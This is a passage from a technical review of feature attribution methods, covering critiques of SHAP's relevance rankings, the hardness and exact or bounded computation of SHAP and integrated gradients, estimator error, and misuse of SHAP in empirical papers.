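| Conservation rule | What quantity passes backwards through the network? | Layer-wise relevance propagation |

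The method in the last row divides the output among the units of each layer in turn, working backward until it reaches the inputs.

Sarpong and Commey argue that every method has some of these choices built in, usually undisclosed, and they offer a ten-item checklist for reporting them. They also argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting attributions is correct until someone has specified which properties an attribution should have. That seems right for attributions but less so for effects, because once the change to be made is specified, the function determines a single effect. Reporting all five choices makes a score reproducible, but as long as the scores must add up to the difference in prediction, no combination of choices will make them equal the removal effects for functions like $x_1x_2$.

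### Can an exact SHAP value be misleading?

In a series of papers with various co-authors, Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva argue that exact SHAP values can rank inputs in the wrong order of importance for the prediction being explained.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) uses a standard of importance based on logic. A set of inputs is sufficient if fixing them at their actual values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other inputs take. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any member were removed. Otherwise it is irrelevant.

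The simplest counterexample, from Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, has two inputs that are each 0 or 1. With one choice of its free parameter, the predictions are:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The case to explain is (1, 1), and the reference gives all four rows equal weight. Fixing $x_1$ at 1 guarantees a prediction of 1, so $x_1$ is relevant and $x_2$ isn't. The average prediction is 0.75 with neither input known, 1 with $x_1$ known, 1.25 with $x_2$ known and 1 with both. The SHAP value of $x_1$ is the average of +0.25 and −0.25, which is 0. The SHAP value of $x_2$ is the average of +0.5 and 0, which is 0.25, so SHAP attributes the whole difference between the prediction and the average prediction to the irrelevant input.

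The removal effects are −0.25 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, so they identify $x_1$ as the relevant input. The single interaction term for $x_1$ is 0.25, and its half of the −0.5 pair term is −0.25, so the two sum to zero.

*Explainability is Not a Game* (2024), the magazine version of the argument, gives a more lifelike example, in which a college predicts how many extracurricular activities a student will take up. The prediction is 1 for every honours student. Among other students, it is 4 for arts students from non-urban homes, 7 for arts students from urban homes and 0 for the rest. For an honours student from an urban home who studies science, the SHAP values are 0 for being an honours student, 1/12 for the urban home and −½ for studying science, although her honours status alone determines the prediction.

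Changing the 4 and the 7 to 2 and 3 leaves the predictions for all honours students and all science students the same, but her scores become 5/18, 1/36 and −2/9, and honours status moves from last place to first. The order reversed because the predictions changed for people quite unlike her.

### Objections and replies

In an example from Marques-Silva and Huang, the output is 1 if input 1 is 0 and exactly one of three other inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. When all four inputs are 0, input 1 is irrelevant but has the largest SHAP score, 0.17, while the relevant inputs have −0.12 each. One could object that this isn't misleading, because the positive sign marks input 1 as pushing away from the prediction of 0. Marques-Silva and Huang reply that input 1 plays no part in fixing the prediction at 0 or in changing it. That is correct if only input 1 changes, but if one of the others switched to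 1, input 1 would decide the output, and its SHAP score reflects that possibility.

The problem also occurs without class labels treated as numbers or abrupt jumps between a few values, which answers another objection, that examples with these features are artificial. Létoffé and colleagues prove that, for any number of inputs from four upwards, there are yes-or-no classifiers in which an irrelevant input gets the largest score. They also construct a continuous function with bounded slope on the square from 0 to 2, and outline how to smooth it further. With the same parameter as in the table, this function equals 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$, and raising $x_1$ slightly above 1 raises the output twice as fast. At (1, 1), the SHAP values are still 0 for $x_1$ and 0.25 for $x_2$.

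Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, define a score as misleading when zero scores and irrelevance fail to coincide. The counterexamples prove that SHAP scores can be misleading in this sense, but a defender of SHAP needn't accept relevance as the right standard. In the two-input table, learning only that $x_2 = 1$ raises the expected prediction from 0.75 to 1.25, and SHAP values average changes of this kind.

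Marques-Silva and Huang point to promises made by earlier advocates, such as Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko's 2010 statement that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0. The Shapley axiom behind that promise applies to inputs that make no difference to any coalition, but Marques-Silva and Huang apply the promise to inputs that make no difference to one case. Many users would read it the same way, so this is a fair criticism of how people have advertised SHAP, but it doesn't show a mathematical error in SHAP.

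Relevance is the better of the two guides to what would change a prediction, but it isn't the same as an effect. If an input is irrelevant, changing it alone can't change the prediction, because the other inputs still include a sufficient set. But changing a relevant input alone may not change the prediction either. For example, when one guarantor is enough and two have signed, each signature is sufficient by itself, so both are relevant, yet withdrawing only one of them changes nothing.

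### The redefined scores

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva don't want to abandon Shapley values. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores* they blame the value function and replace it:

$$v_a(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S \text{ is sufficient for the prediction} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An input is now given credit only when adding it turns an insufficient set of inputs into a sufficient one, just as a voter has power when joining a losing coalition makes it a winning one. The resulting score is provably zero exactly when the input is irrelevant. In the example of the honours student, her honours status scores 1 and every other input scores 0.

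This fixes the ranking problem as they define it, but the new scores are even less suited to predicting effects. They are never negative, so they can't show whether an input raises or lowers the prediction, and they don't reflect the size of any difference in the prediction. Because they must still add up to 1, both guarantors still get ½ whether the lender needs both or only one. They can also be much harder to compute than ordinary SHAP values.

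For predictors with numerical outputs, the user must also choose how large a difference counts as a change, and the answer can depend on this choice. In the two-input table, $x_2$ is irrelevant if the tolerance is below 0.5. For the same set of predictions, Létoffé and colleagues set the tolerance at 0.5 and count differences of 0.5 or less as no change. A prediction of 1.5 is then similar to 1, so fixing $x_2$ at 1 is also sufficient, and both inputs are relevant. Their table lists only $x_1$, but under their definition the new scores should be ½ and ½ instead of 1 and 0.

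*The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) presents a practical version called nuSHAP, which tests sufficiency on a sample of cases instead of every possible input. The paper compares nuSHAP's rankings with those of the SHAP software on 11 datasets, using a measure of overlap that is 1 for identical rankings. The average overlap was 0.84 on iris flowers, 0.37 on census records of adults and 0.00 on images of handwritten digits.

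Marques-Silva and colleagues conclude that SHAP's rankings are misleading in almost all of the tests. The results show that the choice of definition matters a great deal in practice, but they are evidence against SHAP only for someone who already accepts relevance as the standard. Another problem is that nuSHAP checks sufficiency only on the sampled people. If no sampled person with a different prediction has exactly the same income as an applicant, nuSHAP treats income as sufficient, even if the predictor would give a different prediction for someone outside the sample with that income.

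### Possible errors and frequent errors

A counterexample proves that a function with misleading scores exists, but it does not show whether training ever produces one. The worst-case theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues also leave this open, because their measure of performance falls to the level of guessing if the reader fails on even one pair of predictors in the class, however rare such pairs may be.

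Two results come closer to a frequency. Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant yes-or-no functions of four yes-or-no inputs.

| Problem with the exact SHAP values | Functions with at least one such case |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant input has a non-zero score | 99.7% |
| An irrelevant input outranks a relevant one | 61.7% |
| A relevant input has a score of zero | 11.9% |
| An irrelevant input has the largest score of all | 1.9% |

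These percentages overstate how often a single prediction is affected, because a function counts if even one of its 16 cases is bad. Wrong rankings occurred 105,184 times among 1,048,544 combinations of function and case, so they affect at most about 10 percent of combinations. An irrelevant input ranked first in about 0.2 percent. The count also gives every function equal weight, including many that no lender or hospital would train.

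The other result, from Bilodeau and colleagues, averages over the simple curves $f(x) = ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, with $n$ at least 2 and $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that if the average of $X^n$ over the reference is between ½ and 1, a complete and linear attribution has the opposite sign to the slope at least a quarter of the time. The proof also assumes that the average of $X$ is zero, which the statement leaves out. Without that assumption the result can fail. With $n = 2$ and a single reference point at 0.9, for example, the signs disagree less than 1 percent of the time. When the reference is close to the case, the attribution behaves much like a slope because the function has little room to turn between them.

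How often the errors occur in practice therefore depends on the trained network, the reference and the size of the change, so it has to be measured. Bilodeau and colleagues measured it on networks trained on eight standard datasets and found that SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost all of the tests.

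## Computing attributions exactly, and how far the estimates miss

Software can compute exact SHAP values for small neural networks with up to about 25 inputs in a few minutes, and exact integrated gradients for much larger networks built from $\max(0, x)$ units. The difference between these values and the usual estimates is the computation error, which ranges from negligible to almost half of the attribution, depending on the method and the number of samples.

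### Why exact SHAP values are hard to compute

The SHAP formula uses the worth of every coalition, and $n$ inputs have $2^n$ coalitions. With 100 reference cases, each coalition takes 100 runs of the network. For 20 inputs, that is about 105 million runs, which Boetius and colleagues completed in 9 seconds on a graphics card, using a small network. At the same rate, 60 inputs would take more than 300,000 years.

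Computing SHAP values exactly for neural networks is #P-hard ("sharp-P-hard"), which limits how much time an algorithm could save by not listing the coalitions. The class #P consists of counting problems, such as finding how many combinations of yes/no answers meet a list of conditions. The better-known class NP covers only whether such a combination exists. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in #P, and no known algorithm solves all of those without its running time growing extremely fast as the problems get larger.

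Because SHAP values satisfy completeness, they can be used to count the input combinations for which a function outputs 1. Take a function with $n$ yes/no inputs and an output of 0 or 1, and let the reference be all $2^n$ input combinations. Completeness means that the SHAP values add up to $f(x)$ minus the average output, so subtracting their sum from $f(x)$ gives the average. Multiplying the average by $2^n$ gives the number of combinations with an output of 1. For example, suppose a lender approves a loan only if both guarantors sign. When both have signed, each SHAP value is ⅜, so the average output is 1 − ¾ = ¼. Multiplying this by the four possible combinations shows that one of them gets the loan.

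Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, proved that the link also runs the other way when inputs are independent. Let each input keep its actual value with probability $q$ and otherwise take a value from the reference. The average prediction is then

$$E(q) = \sum_{k=0}^{n} q^k (1-q)^{n-k}\, V_k$$

where $V_k$ is the total worth of all coalitions with $k$ members. Calculating $E(q)$ for $n + 1$ different values of $q$ gives $n + 1$ linear equations, whose solution is $V_0, \dots, V_n$. To get the SHAP value of input $i$, the analyst does this for the other inputs twice, once with input $i$ at its actual value and once with it drawn from the reference. The totals for each size are enough because the Shapley weights depend only on a coalition's size.

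The hard part of computing attributions exactly is averaging the function over exponentially many combinations of inputs, not the number of coalitions. For linear regression this is trivial, because the average output is the output at the average input. Van den Broeck and colleagues show that it is #P-hard for logistic regression, which passes one weighted sum through an S-shaped curve. It is also #P-hard for networks with S-shaped (sigmoid) units.

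Hardness results describe the worst case, so attributions may still be easy to compute for a particular trained network. Approximation can also be hard in the worst case. In *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021) studied simple yes/no rules such as "approve if A and B hold, or if C and D hold". Under widely believed assumptions, no efficient algorithm can approximate the SHAP values of all such rules to within a chosen percentage of their size. If the rules may join any number of conditions with "and", no efficient algorithm can always decide which of two inputs has the higher SHAP value.

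Estimates can still be accurate in absolute terms. Suppose predictions lie between 0 and 1. Draw a random order of the inputs and a random reference case, switch the inputs to their actual values in that order, and record how much the prediction changes when input $i$ switches. The SHAP value is the average of such changes. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives a number of draws $m$ that keeps the error below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$:

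$$m = \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

For an error of at most 0.01 with 95 percent probability, this is about 74,000 draws, or 148,000 runs, however many inputs there are. Estimation becomes difficult when the analyst needs to resolve values, or differences between values, much smaller than 0.01.

### Models with cheap exact values

Linear and additive models have the short formulas derived earlier. Exact attributions are also easy to compute for decision trees, because only the inputs tested on the way to a leaf affect whether a case reaches it. For the marginal version of SHAP, an algorithm can therefore work through the leaves instead of the coalitions. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that computing the conditional version is #P-hard even for trees when recorded cases are the reference.

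Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, extend the list to tensor trains. A function of many inputs can be written as an enormous table with one entry for each combination of input values. A tensor network stores this table as a product of many small tables, and a tensor train arranges the small tables in a row, each connected only to its neighbours. An algorithm can then average out the inputs one at a time along the row while counting how many have joined the coalition. Marzouk and colleagues prove that this takes polynomial time, and very little time on many parallel processors. Trees, collections of trees and linear models can be converted into tensor trains. The problem is #P-hard again for tensor networks with arbitrary connections.

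They use the same conversion to study what makes exact SHAP hard to compute for binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations can only be +1 or −1. The problem is hard even with a single hidden layer, but narrowing the network makes it easier. The running time is a polynomial multiplied by $R^W$, where $W$ is the number of units in the widest layer and $R$ is how many of a unit's inputs must agree before it switches on. With $R = 10$, this factor is 1,000 for a width of 3 and $10^{30}$ for a width of 30.

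Another approach is to train a network that makes the values easy to read off. In *HarsanyiNet* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023), each hidden unit $u$ depends on a set of inputs $R_u$ and outputs zero if any one of them is at its reference value. The prediction is a weighted sum of these units, so each unit supplies one interaction term. Dividing each term equally among its inputs, as before, gives the SHAP values:

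$$\phi_i = \sum_{u\,:\,i \in R_u} \frac{w_u z_u(x)}{|R_u|}$$

Here $z_u(x)$ is the unit's output and $w_u$ its weight. One run of the network provides everything in the formula. HarsanyiNet classified 89.3 percent of the CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. A shallow version of ShapNet, an earlier network with exact SHAP values, classified only 20.5 percent correctly because it allows only a few inputs to interact. HarsanyiNet's reference is fixed at zero, however. For images, its inputs are the outputs of an ordinary first stage of the network, so the exact values belong to positions in an intermediate layer rather than to pixels.

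Heidari, Li and Rabusseau (2025), in *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks*, fit a tensor network to the original network's behaviour near the case being explained, without changing the original network. Their method reproduced the fitted model's exact values and ran 25 to 1,000 times faster than KernelSHAP-IQ, a sampler that also estimates interactions. The values describe the original network only as well as the fitted model does. *QuadraSHAP* (2026), which is for models with a product structure, lets the user choose an error tolerance and calculates in advance how many evaluation points will guarantee it.

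### How the common estimators work

KernelSHAP turns the problem into a regression. It samples coalitions, runs the network to find their worth, and fits a linear model with one coefficient per input. If the regression includes every coalition $S$ with the weight

$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

and must match the empty and full coalitions exactly, its coefficients are the SHAP values. With a sample of coalitions, they are estimates. LeverageSHAP, which Christopher Musco and R. Teal Witter introduced in 2025, solves the same regression but picks coalitions differently. KernelSHAP mostly draws very small and very large ones, whereas LeverageSHAP gives every size an equal chance. This comes with a proof that a number of runs only slightly more than proportional to $n$ is enough for a stated accuracy.

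TreeMSR, from Witter, Liu and Musco, fits a collection of decision trees to the model's outputs on the sampled coalitions and computes the trees' exact SHAP values, which is fast. It then uses the samples to estimate the SHAP values of the difference between the model's outputs and the trees' predictions, and adds them to the trees' values. This difference is smaller when the trees fit better.

DeepSHAP and FastSHAP avoid sampling coalitions for each new case. DeepSHAP takes the difference between the prediction and the reference prediction and passes it backwards through the layers, using a fixed rule for each type of layer. FastSHAP trains a second network to output the SHAP values directly. Both are very fast, but running them longer doesn't make them more accurate, whereas taking four times as many samples with a sampler roughly halves the error.

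### Verified SHAP step by step

Verified SHAP, the bounding method that Boetius and colleagues presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, works on ordinary networks. It borrows from neural network verification, a field that develops proofs about what a network can output, for instance that no small change to an image will alter its label. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Put all the coalitions into one group.
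2. For each group, calculate bounds on how much the input can change the prediction when it joins any coalition in the group.
3. Multiply the bounds by the group's total Shapley weight and add up the results over all groups. This gives a lower and an upper bound on the SHAP value.
4. Choose the groups that contribute most to the gap between the bounds. Split each in two, one part with the coalitions that contain some other input and one with those that don't.
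5. Repeat from step 2 until the bounds meet or are close enough. Groups whose bounds already meet need no further splitting.

Bound propagation makes the second step possible. The algorithm represents a coalition as a list of switches, one per input, each set to 1 for the input's actual value or 0 for its reference value. In a group of coalitions, some switches are fixed and the others are free. To cover the whole group in one calculation, the algorithm lets each free switch take any value from 0 to 1 and computes, layer by layer, the range of values each unit can reach.

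The weights for the third step have a simple formula. If every coalition in a group contains the same $r$ inputs, and splitting has fixed $s$ inputs in total as either in or out, the group's weight is

$$\Lambda = \frac{1}{(s+1)\binom{s}{r}}$$

A network with one unit shows the procedure at work:

$$f(x) = \max(0,\; x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3 - 2)$$

Suppose the case is (1, 1, 1), the reference is (0, 0, 0), and we want to bound the SHAP value of $x_1$. With the switches for $x_2$ and $x_3$ free, the output lies between 0 and 2 when $x_1$ is on and between 0 and 1 when it is off. Subtracting the second range from the first shows that turning $x_1$ on changes the output by between −1 and 2. The only group has weight 1, so the SHAP value also lies between −1 and 2.

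The algorithm then splits the four coalitions into two groups, those without $x_2$ and those with it. Without $x_2$, the unit never switches on, so adding $x_1$ changes nothing. With $x_2$, the output is $1 + m_3$ when $x_1$ is on and $m_3$ when it is off, where $m_3$ is the switch for $x_3$. Simple ranges would only bound the difference between 0 and 2, but the algorithm propagates linear expressions, so $m_3$ cancels and the difference is exactly 1. Each group has a weight of ½, so the SHAP value is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½.

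For a linear function, the algorithm finishes at the first step. Networks of $\max(0, x)$ units are piecewise linear, so the algorithm can stop once the change in the prediction is linear within every group. The full algorithm bounds all the SHAP values at once by bounding the worth of the coalitions themselves and reusing the groups for each input.

### What Verified SHAP achieved

Boetius and colleagues trained networks on standard tabular datasets and explained ten cases from each dataset, using 100 reference cases and a limit of 600 seconds per explanation. For comparison, they ran ExactSHAP, which lists every coalition. The table shows median times, where "within 10%" means that each SHAP value is known to within plus or minus 10 percent of the network's output.

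| Data | Inputs | ExactSHAP | Within 10% | Within 1% | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 16 | 4 s | 18 s | 18 s | 18 s |
| German credit | 20 | 9 s | 16 s | 19 s | 20 s |
| Mushrooms | 22 | – | 17 s | 20 s | 25 s |
| Credit card default | 23 | – | 127 s | 132 s | 133 s |
| Cars | 25 | – | 81 s | 213 s | 316 s |
| Steel faults | 27 | – | 37 s | 322 s | – |
| Breast cancer | 30 | – | 49 s | 322 s | – |
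| Annealing of steel | 38 | – | 269 s | – | – |
| Sonar | 60 | – | 13 s | – | – |

Listing the coalitions was faster up to 20 inputs but ran out of memory beyond that. Verified SHAP produced exact values for up to $2^{25}$ coalitions, about 34 million, and bounds within 10 percent for up to $2^{60}$. If 60 inputs shared the output equally, each would get less than 2 percent of it, so bounds this wide can determine the signs of only the largest values. In a separate run on one sonar case, the margin narrowed to 1.1 percent after 400 seconds.

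The algorithm failed to reach 10 percent on three datasets: hepatitis C, lung cancer and the popularity of online news. Network size doesn't explain the failures. The lung cancer network had 56 inputs but only two hidden layers of four units, while the sonar network, on which the algorithm did reach 10 percent, had two layers of 32. The three networks it failed on were poor predictors, with 25, 57 and 66 percent correct on test data, so they may have learned irregular functions that are hard to bound. The width of the first bounds strongly predicted how many groups the algorithm would need, so users can spot a difficult case early.

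It also handled much wider networks on the mushroom data. When Boetius and colleagues increased the single hidden layer to 32,768 units, the running time grew only in proportion to the number of weights. They suspect that these networks had all learned similar functions, so the result may not carry over to networks that are large because their task is complex.

For the image result, they divided a picture of a handwritten digit into an 8 × 8 grid, which gives $2^{64}$ coalitions, and computed all 64 exact values in 34 seconds. The method could skip most coalitions because many had exactly the same worth. The choice of a black image as the reference probably helped, because these digits are white on black and replacing a background square with black doesn't change the picture.

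### How far the SHAP estimates miss

Chen and colleagues measured the errors of DeepSHAP and FastSHAP on HarsanyiNets with few enough inputs to list every coalition. The figures are root mean squared errors in the units of each network's output, so they can be compared only within a row.

| Data | Inputs | DeepSHAP | FastSHAP | HarsanyiNet's own values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 12 | 0.701 | 0.270 | 0.00000002 |
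| Yeast proteins | 8 | 1.311 | 0.467 | 0.00000003 |
| TV news | 10 | 0.758 | 0.526 | 0.00000006 |

FastSHAP was more accurate than DeepSHAP every time, but neither was close to exact. DeepSHAP's errors could be smaller on ordinary networks, whose units behave differently from HarsanyiNet's and may suit its rules better. Chen and colleagues also found that samplers such as KernelSHAP usually needed thousands of runs to become relatively accurate. With 12 inputs and one reference point, sampling on that scale is unnecessary because $2^{12}$ = 4,096 runs give the exact answer.

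With Verified SHAP, Boetius and colleagues could test samplers on more inputs. LeverageSHAP was more accurate than KernelSHAP, as earlier tests on smaller problems had suggested. TreeMSR's accuracy varied widely between datasets, which earlier tests on tree models had not revealed.

They also ran KernelSHAP and TreeMSR on the mushroom, credit card and car data, with as many samples as the graphics card could hold. Neither estimator was as accurate as Verified SHAP. A single KernelSHAP run on the mushroom data took about 3.5 seconds, compared with 25 seconds for the exact values. But one run doesn't show how large its error is, so they repeated each estimate 100 times, which took 346 seconds. This comparison somewhat disadvantages the estimators, because ten repetitions would already give a rough idea of the error, and averaging 100 would cut the random part of it about tenfold.

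### Exact integrated gradients

Software normally approximates the integral in integrated gradients from a limited number of points. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, showed how to compute it exactly for networks that are linear in pieces. Along a straight line, the gradient of such a network changes only where some unit switches on or off. Their algorithm finds these points for the first layer, then finds the further switching points of the second layer within each piece, and so on through the network. If $\alpha_0 = 0 < \alpha_1 < \dots < \alpha_K = 1$ are the resulting positions along the line, then

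$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\sum_{r=1}^{K} (\alpha_r - \alpha_{r-1})\,g_i^{(r)}$$

where $g_i^{(r)}$ is the gradient for input $i$ anywhere inside piece $r$.

They used this to check the standard approximation on three image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, with a black image as the reference. Following the usual advice, they added points until the attributions roughly added up to the difference between the predictions for the image and the reference. The mean relative errors were 25, 24 and 45 percent.

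Errors this large can pass the check because they cancel. Consider

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \max(0,\, 10x_1 - 4) + 10x_2 - \max(0,\, 10x_2 - 4)$$

at (1, 1) with a reference of (0, 0). Along the line, the prediction responds only to $x_2$ for the first 40 percent of the way and only to $x_1$ after that.

| Evenly spaced points, starting at the reference | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 10 |
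| 4 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Exact | 6 | 4 | 10 |

The sum is right in every row. With three points, the wrong input comes first, and the completeness check can't detect it.

Using more points reduces the error with little extra computation. On the three CIFAR-10 networks, Sotoudeh and Thakur needed an average of 137, 150 and 269 points to get within 5 percent of the exact values, leaving out images that needed more than 1,000. The trapezoidal rule, which gives half weight to the two endpoints, reduced these averages to 92, 92 and 223. The exact calculation needed one gradient for each piece, an average of 14,065 for the largest network. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore suggest computing exact values on a test set to find out how many points are enough, then using that many in everyday work.

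Their algorithm also computes exact curves of effects. In one example, a toy lending network scores a 20-year-old who earns \$30,000 and expects to earn \$50,000 by age 30. Age and income change together, so the curve shows a total effect along an assumed path. The approval score stays at 0 until age 23⅓ and then rises steadily, while the extra premium falls to 0 by age 26⅔. In a network that advises pilots on avoiding collisions, they found that the advice changed from a weak to a strong left turn over a stretch that a plot from sampled points had missed.

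The tool SyReNN (2021) later extended the calculation from lines to two-dimensional slices. Practitioners still generally approximate. Captum, a widely used attribution library, uses 50 points by default, spaced by a more accurate rule than the one Sotoudeh and Thakur tested. Their exact method doesn't carry over directly to today's language models, because these contain smooth functions that no finite number of straight pieces can reproduce.

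### Turning a network into a decision tree

A network of $\max(0, x)$ units can also be rewritten as a decision tree. Each branching point tests whether a unit is on, and each leaf contains the linear function that applies for that pattern of units. The two-unit network used earlier, $\max(0, x) - 3\max(0, x - 1)$, becomes a tree with three leaves:

| Condition | Prediction |
|---|---|
| $x \le 0$ | $0$ |
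| $0 < x \le 1$ | $x$ |
| $x > 1$ | $3 - 2x$ |

In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) present RENTT, a faster way to do this that also handles convolutional and recurrent networks. The tree gives exactly the same predictions as the network. With many inputs, however, each test involves a weighted sum of them, so the tree is hard to read. The researchers therefore derive importance scores from it for one case, a region or all the data. The tree can also become enormous, since 100 units have $2^{100}$ on-off patterns, although many never occur. Monke and colleagues report that the method may still struggle with image tasks.

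Monke and colleagues describe their scores as the "ground truth" and report that LIME and SHAP give different explanations, with the differences growing as the task becomes more complex. Most of this disagreement probably comes from different definitions of importance. In the small tree above, the leaf for $x = 1.5$ has a slope of −2. With a reference of $x = 0$, integrated gradients and SHAP give $x$ a score of 0, because the predictions at 0 and 1.5 are the same. The slope and the score are both exact. Monke and colleagues acknowledge that "importance" has several meanings and that such comparisons may favour whichever meaning the researcher prefers.

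### Is exactness worth the cost?

Guaranteed bounds are useful well before they narrow to the exact value. If a SHAP value lies between 0.2 and 0.3, it is certainly positive and certainly larger than that of an input whose value lies between 0.05 and 0.15. Sampling cannot provide this certainty. Exact values are also reproducible, whereas two KernelSHAP runs with different random samples may give the same person different explanations.

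The best argument for exact methods is that they can measure the error in approximate ones. Without them, researchers would not have known that the usual check on integrated gradients could leave errors of 25 to 45 percent. Such tests only need to be run occasionally, so the amount of computation matters less.

Exact computation is hard to justify for routine explanations. At 133 seconds per case, explaining 100,000 credit card decisions would keep one graphics card busy for about five months, and the networks in these tests are tiny by current standards. For many purposes, an estimate with a known margin of error is good enough, and a sampler can reach a useful margin in a fraction of the time.

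Exact values also depend on the reference set. Boetius and colleagues compute them for a set of 100 cases, and a different 100 cases would give different values. For example, if a credit score is 2 × income + 4 × savings, the exact SHAP value of income is twice the applicant's income minus twice the average income in the reference set. With 100 random people, that average has a standard error of 0.1, so a SHAP value of −2 for the whole population would be estimated with a standard error of 0.2. Removing a computation error of 1 percent makes little difference when the choice of reference cases changes the result by 10 percent.

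### When the error changes which input comes first

Many explanations name only the most important inputs, so a small error matters if it changes their order. If every estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of its exact value, two inputs are certain to be in the right order when their estimates differ by more than $2\varepsilon$. For estimates with random errors, the chance of a wrong order depends on the true gap divided by the standard error of the estimated gap. If the errors are roughly normal and average zero, the chances are:

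| True gap ÷ standard error of the gap | Chance of the wrong order |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% |
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% |

Quadrupling the number of samples doubles the ratio, so a moderate gap soon becomes enough to rank two inputs reliably. When two inputs are nearly tied, no practical number of samples will separate them reliably. When several inputs are close to the top, the chance that the wrong one comes first is higher than the table's figures.

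Repeating the calculation reveals random errors but not systematic ones. DeepSHAP with a fixed set of reference cases and integrated gradients with three fixed points each give the same answer every time, even when the order is wrong. To detect such errors, the analyst has to compare DeepSHAP with a sampler or an exact method, and increase the number of points in integrated gradients to see whether the order changes.

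The choice of reference can also change the order of the inputs, even when the attributions are computed exactly. Suppose an applicant has an income of −1 and savings of −0.55. Against the whole population, the exact SHAP values are −2 for income and −2.2 for savings, so low savings are the main reason for the low score. If the lender instead uses 100 randomly chosen people as the reference, the gap of 0.2 has a standard error of 0.2, and income will rank first in about one draw in six.

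## Simulations and benchmarks in which the true effects are known

Researchers who generate their own data, or set a network's weights by hand, know the true effects and can check attributions against them. On simulated linear data, SHAP did very well in one study and no better than chance in another, largely because the two studies treated different effects as the true ones.

### Reading SHAP values as facts about the data

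Many researchers use SHAP to study the world rather than a predictor. For example, they train a model to predict which customers will leave, run SHAP on the model, and report the results as facts about customers. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) examined how common this is by reviewing business papers that use SHAP or LIME.

In the first version of their study, from August 2024, 42 percent of 150 papers drew conclusions about the data from explanations of a model, and another 15 percent were ambiguous. In a later version, which covers 181 papers, the share was 42.5 percent. It was 16.1 percent among the 56 papers in leading journals and about 54 percent among the rest. For the later version, people and a language model both classified the papers, and the researchers settled any disagreements.

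Simple arithmetic shows that some of the claims they found are wrong. One type of claim is that inputs with a positive average SHAP value should be chosen because they raise the outcome. But for a linear or additive function, an input's SHAP values average exactly zero over the reference cases, whatever its effect. A positive average therefore comes from computation error or a difference between the cases explained and the reference cases.

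### One hundred linear datasets

Wang and colleagues simulated 100 datasets with linear effects and between 3 and 100 inputs, then trained predictors on them. They checked whether explanations of the predictors gave the inputs' effects the right signs, ranked the inputs correctly, and identified the right top inputs. They compared the explanations with each input's effect on the simulated outcome, not its effect on the prediction.

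With more than about 20 inputs, the signs of the SHAP values were right no more often than chance. A perfect predictor with exact SHAP values could do just as badly, because in a linear model a SHAP value has the opposite sign from the effect whenever the input is below its mean. So this result isn't evidence that the predictors had learned the wrong effects.

Wang and colleagues got better results by dividing each SHAP value by the input's distance from its mean. If $\beta_i$ is the true effect of input $i$ and $\hat\beta_i$ its effect in a fitted linear model, the linear formula from earlier gives

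$$\frac{\phi_i}{x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i]} = \hat\beta_i = \beta_i + (\hat\beta_i - \beta_i)$$

Dividing a SHAP value by the input's deviation from its mean removes the difference in definition between the SHAP value and the effect, and leaves $\hat\beta_i - \beta_i$, the error of the fitted model. It also magnifies any computation error when the input is close to its mean. If an estimated SHAP value is off by 0.05 and the input is 0.1 from its mean, the estimated effect is off by 0.5.

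The repair works because the simulated effects are linear. The analyst could have obtained the same result from two runs of the model, since $\hat\beta_i$ is the forward difference for a one-unit change.

### Accurate models with the wrong effects

The later version replaces the sign test with one that avoids the problem. It moves input $j$ by $\delta$, computes the SHAP value again, and checks whether the SHAP value and the true outcome moved in the same direction:

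$$\operatorname{sign}\bigl[\phi_j(x_j + \delta, x_{-j}) - \phi_j(x)\bigr] = \operatorname{sign}\bigl[G(x_j + \delta, x_{-j}) - G(x)\bigr]$$

Here $G$ is the function that generated the outcomes. For a linear model, the mean cancels on the left and the change is $\hat\beta_j\delta$, so a perfect predictor gets a perfect score. The revised ranking test similarly compares the average absolute SHAP values of the fitted model with those of $G$, so both sides use the same definition of importance.

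The remaining discrepancy is mostly the fitted model's error, although the definitions can still differ when inputs interact. Suppose $G = x_1x_2$, the inputs are independent with mean 1, and the predictor is perfect. For a case with $x_2 = -0.5$, raising $x_1$ by $\delta$ lowers the outcome by $0.5\delta$ but raises the SHAP value of $x_1$ by $0.25\delta$, because SHAP averages the effect at this case's $x_2$ with the effect at the mean of $x_2$.

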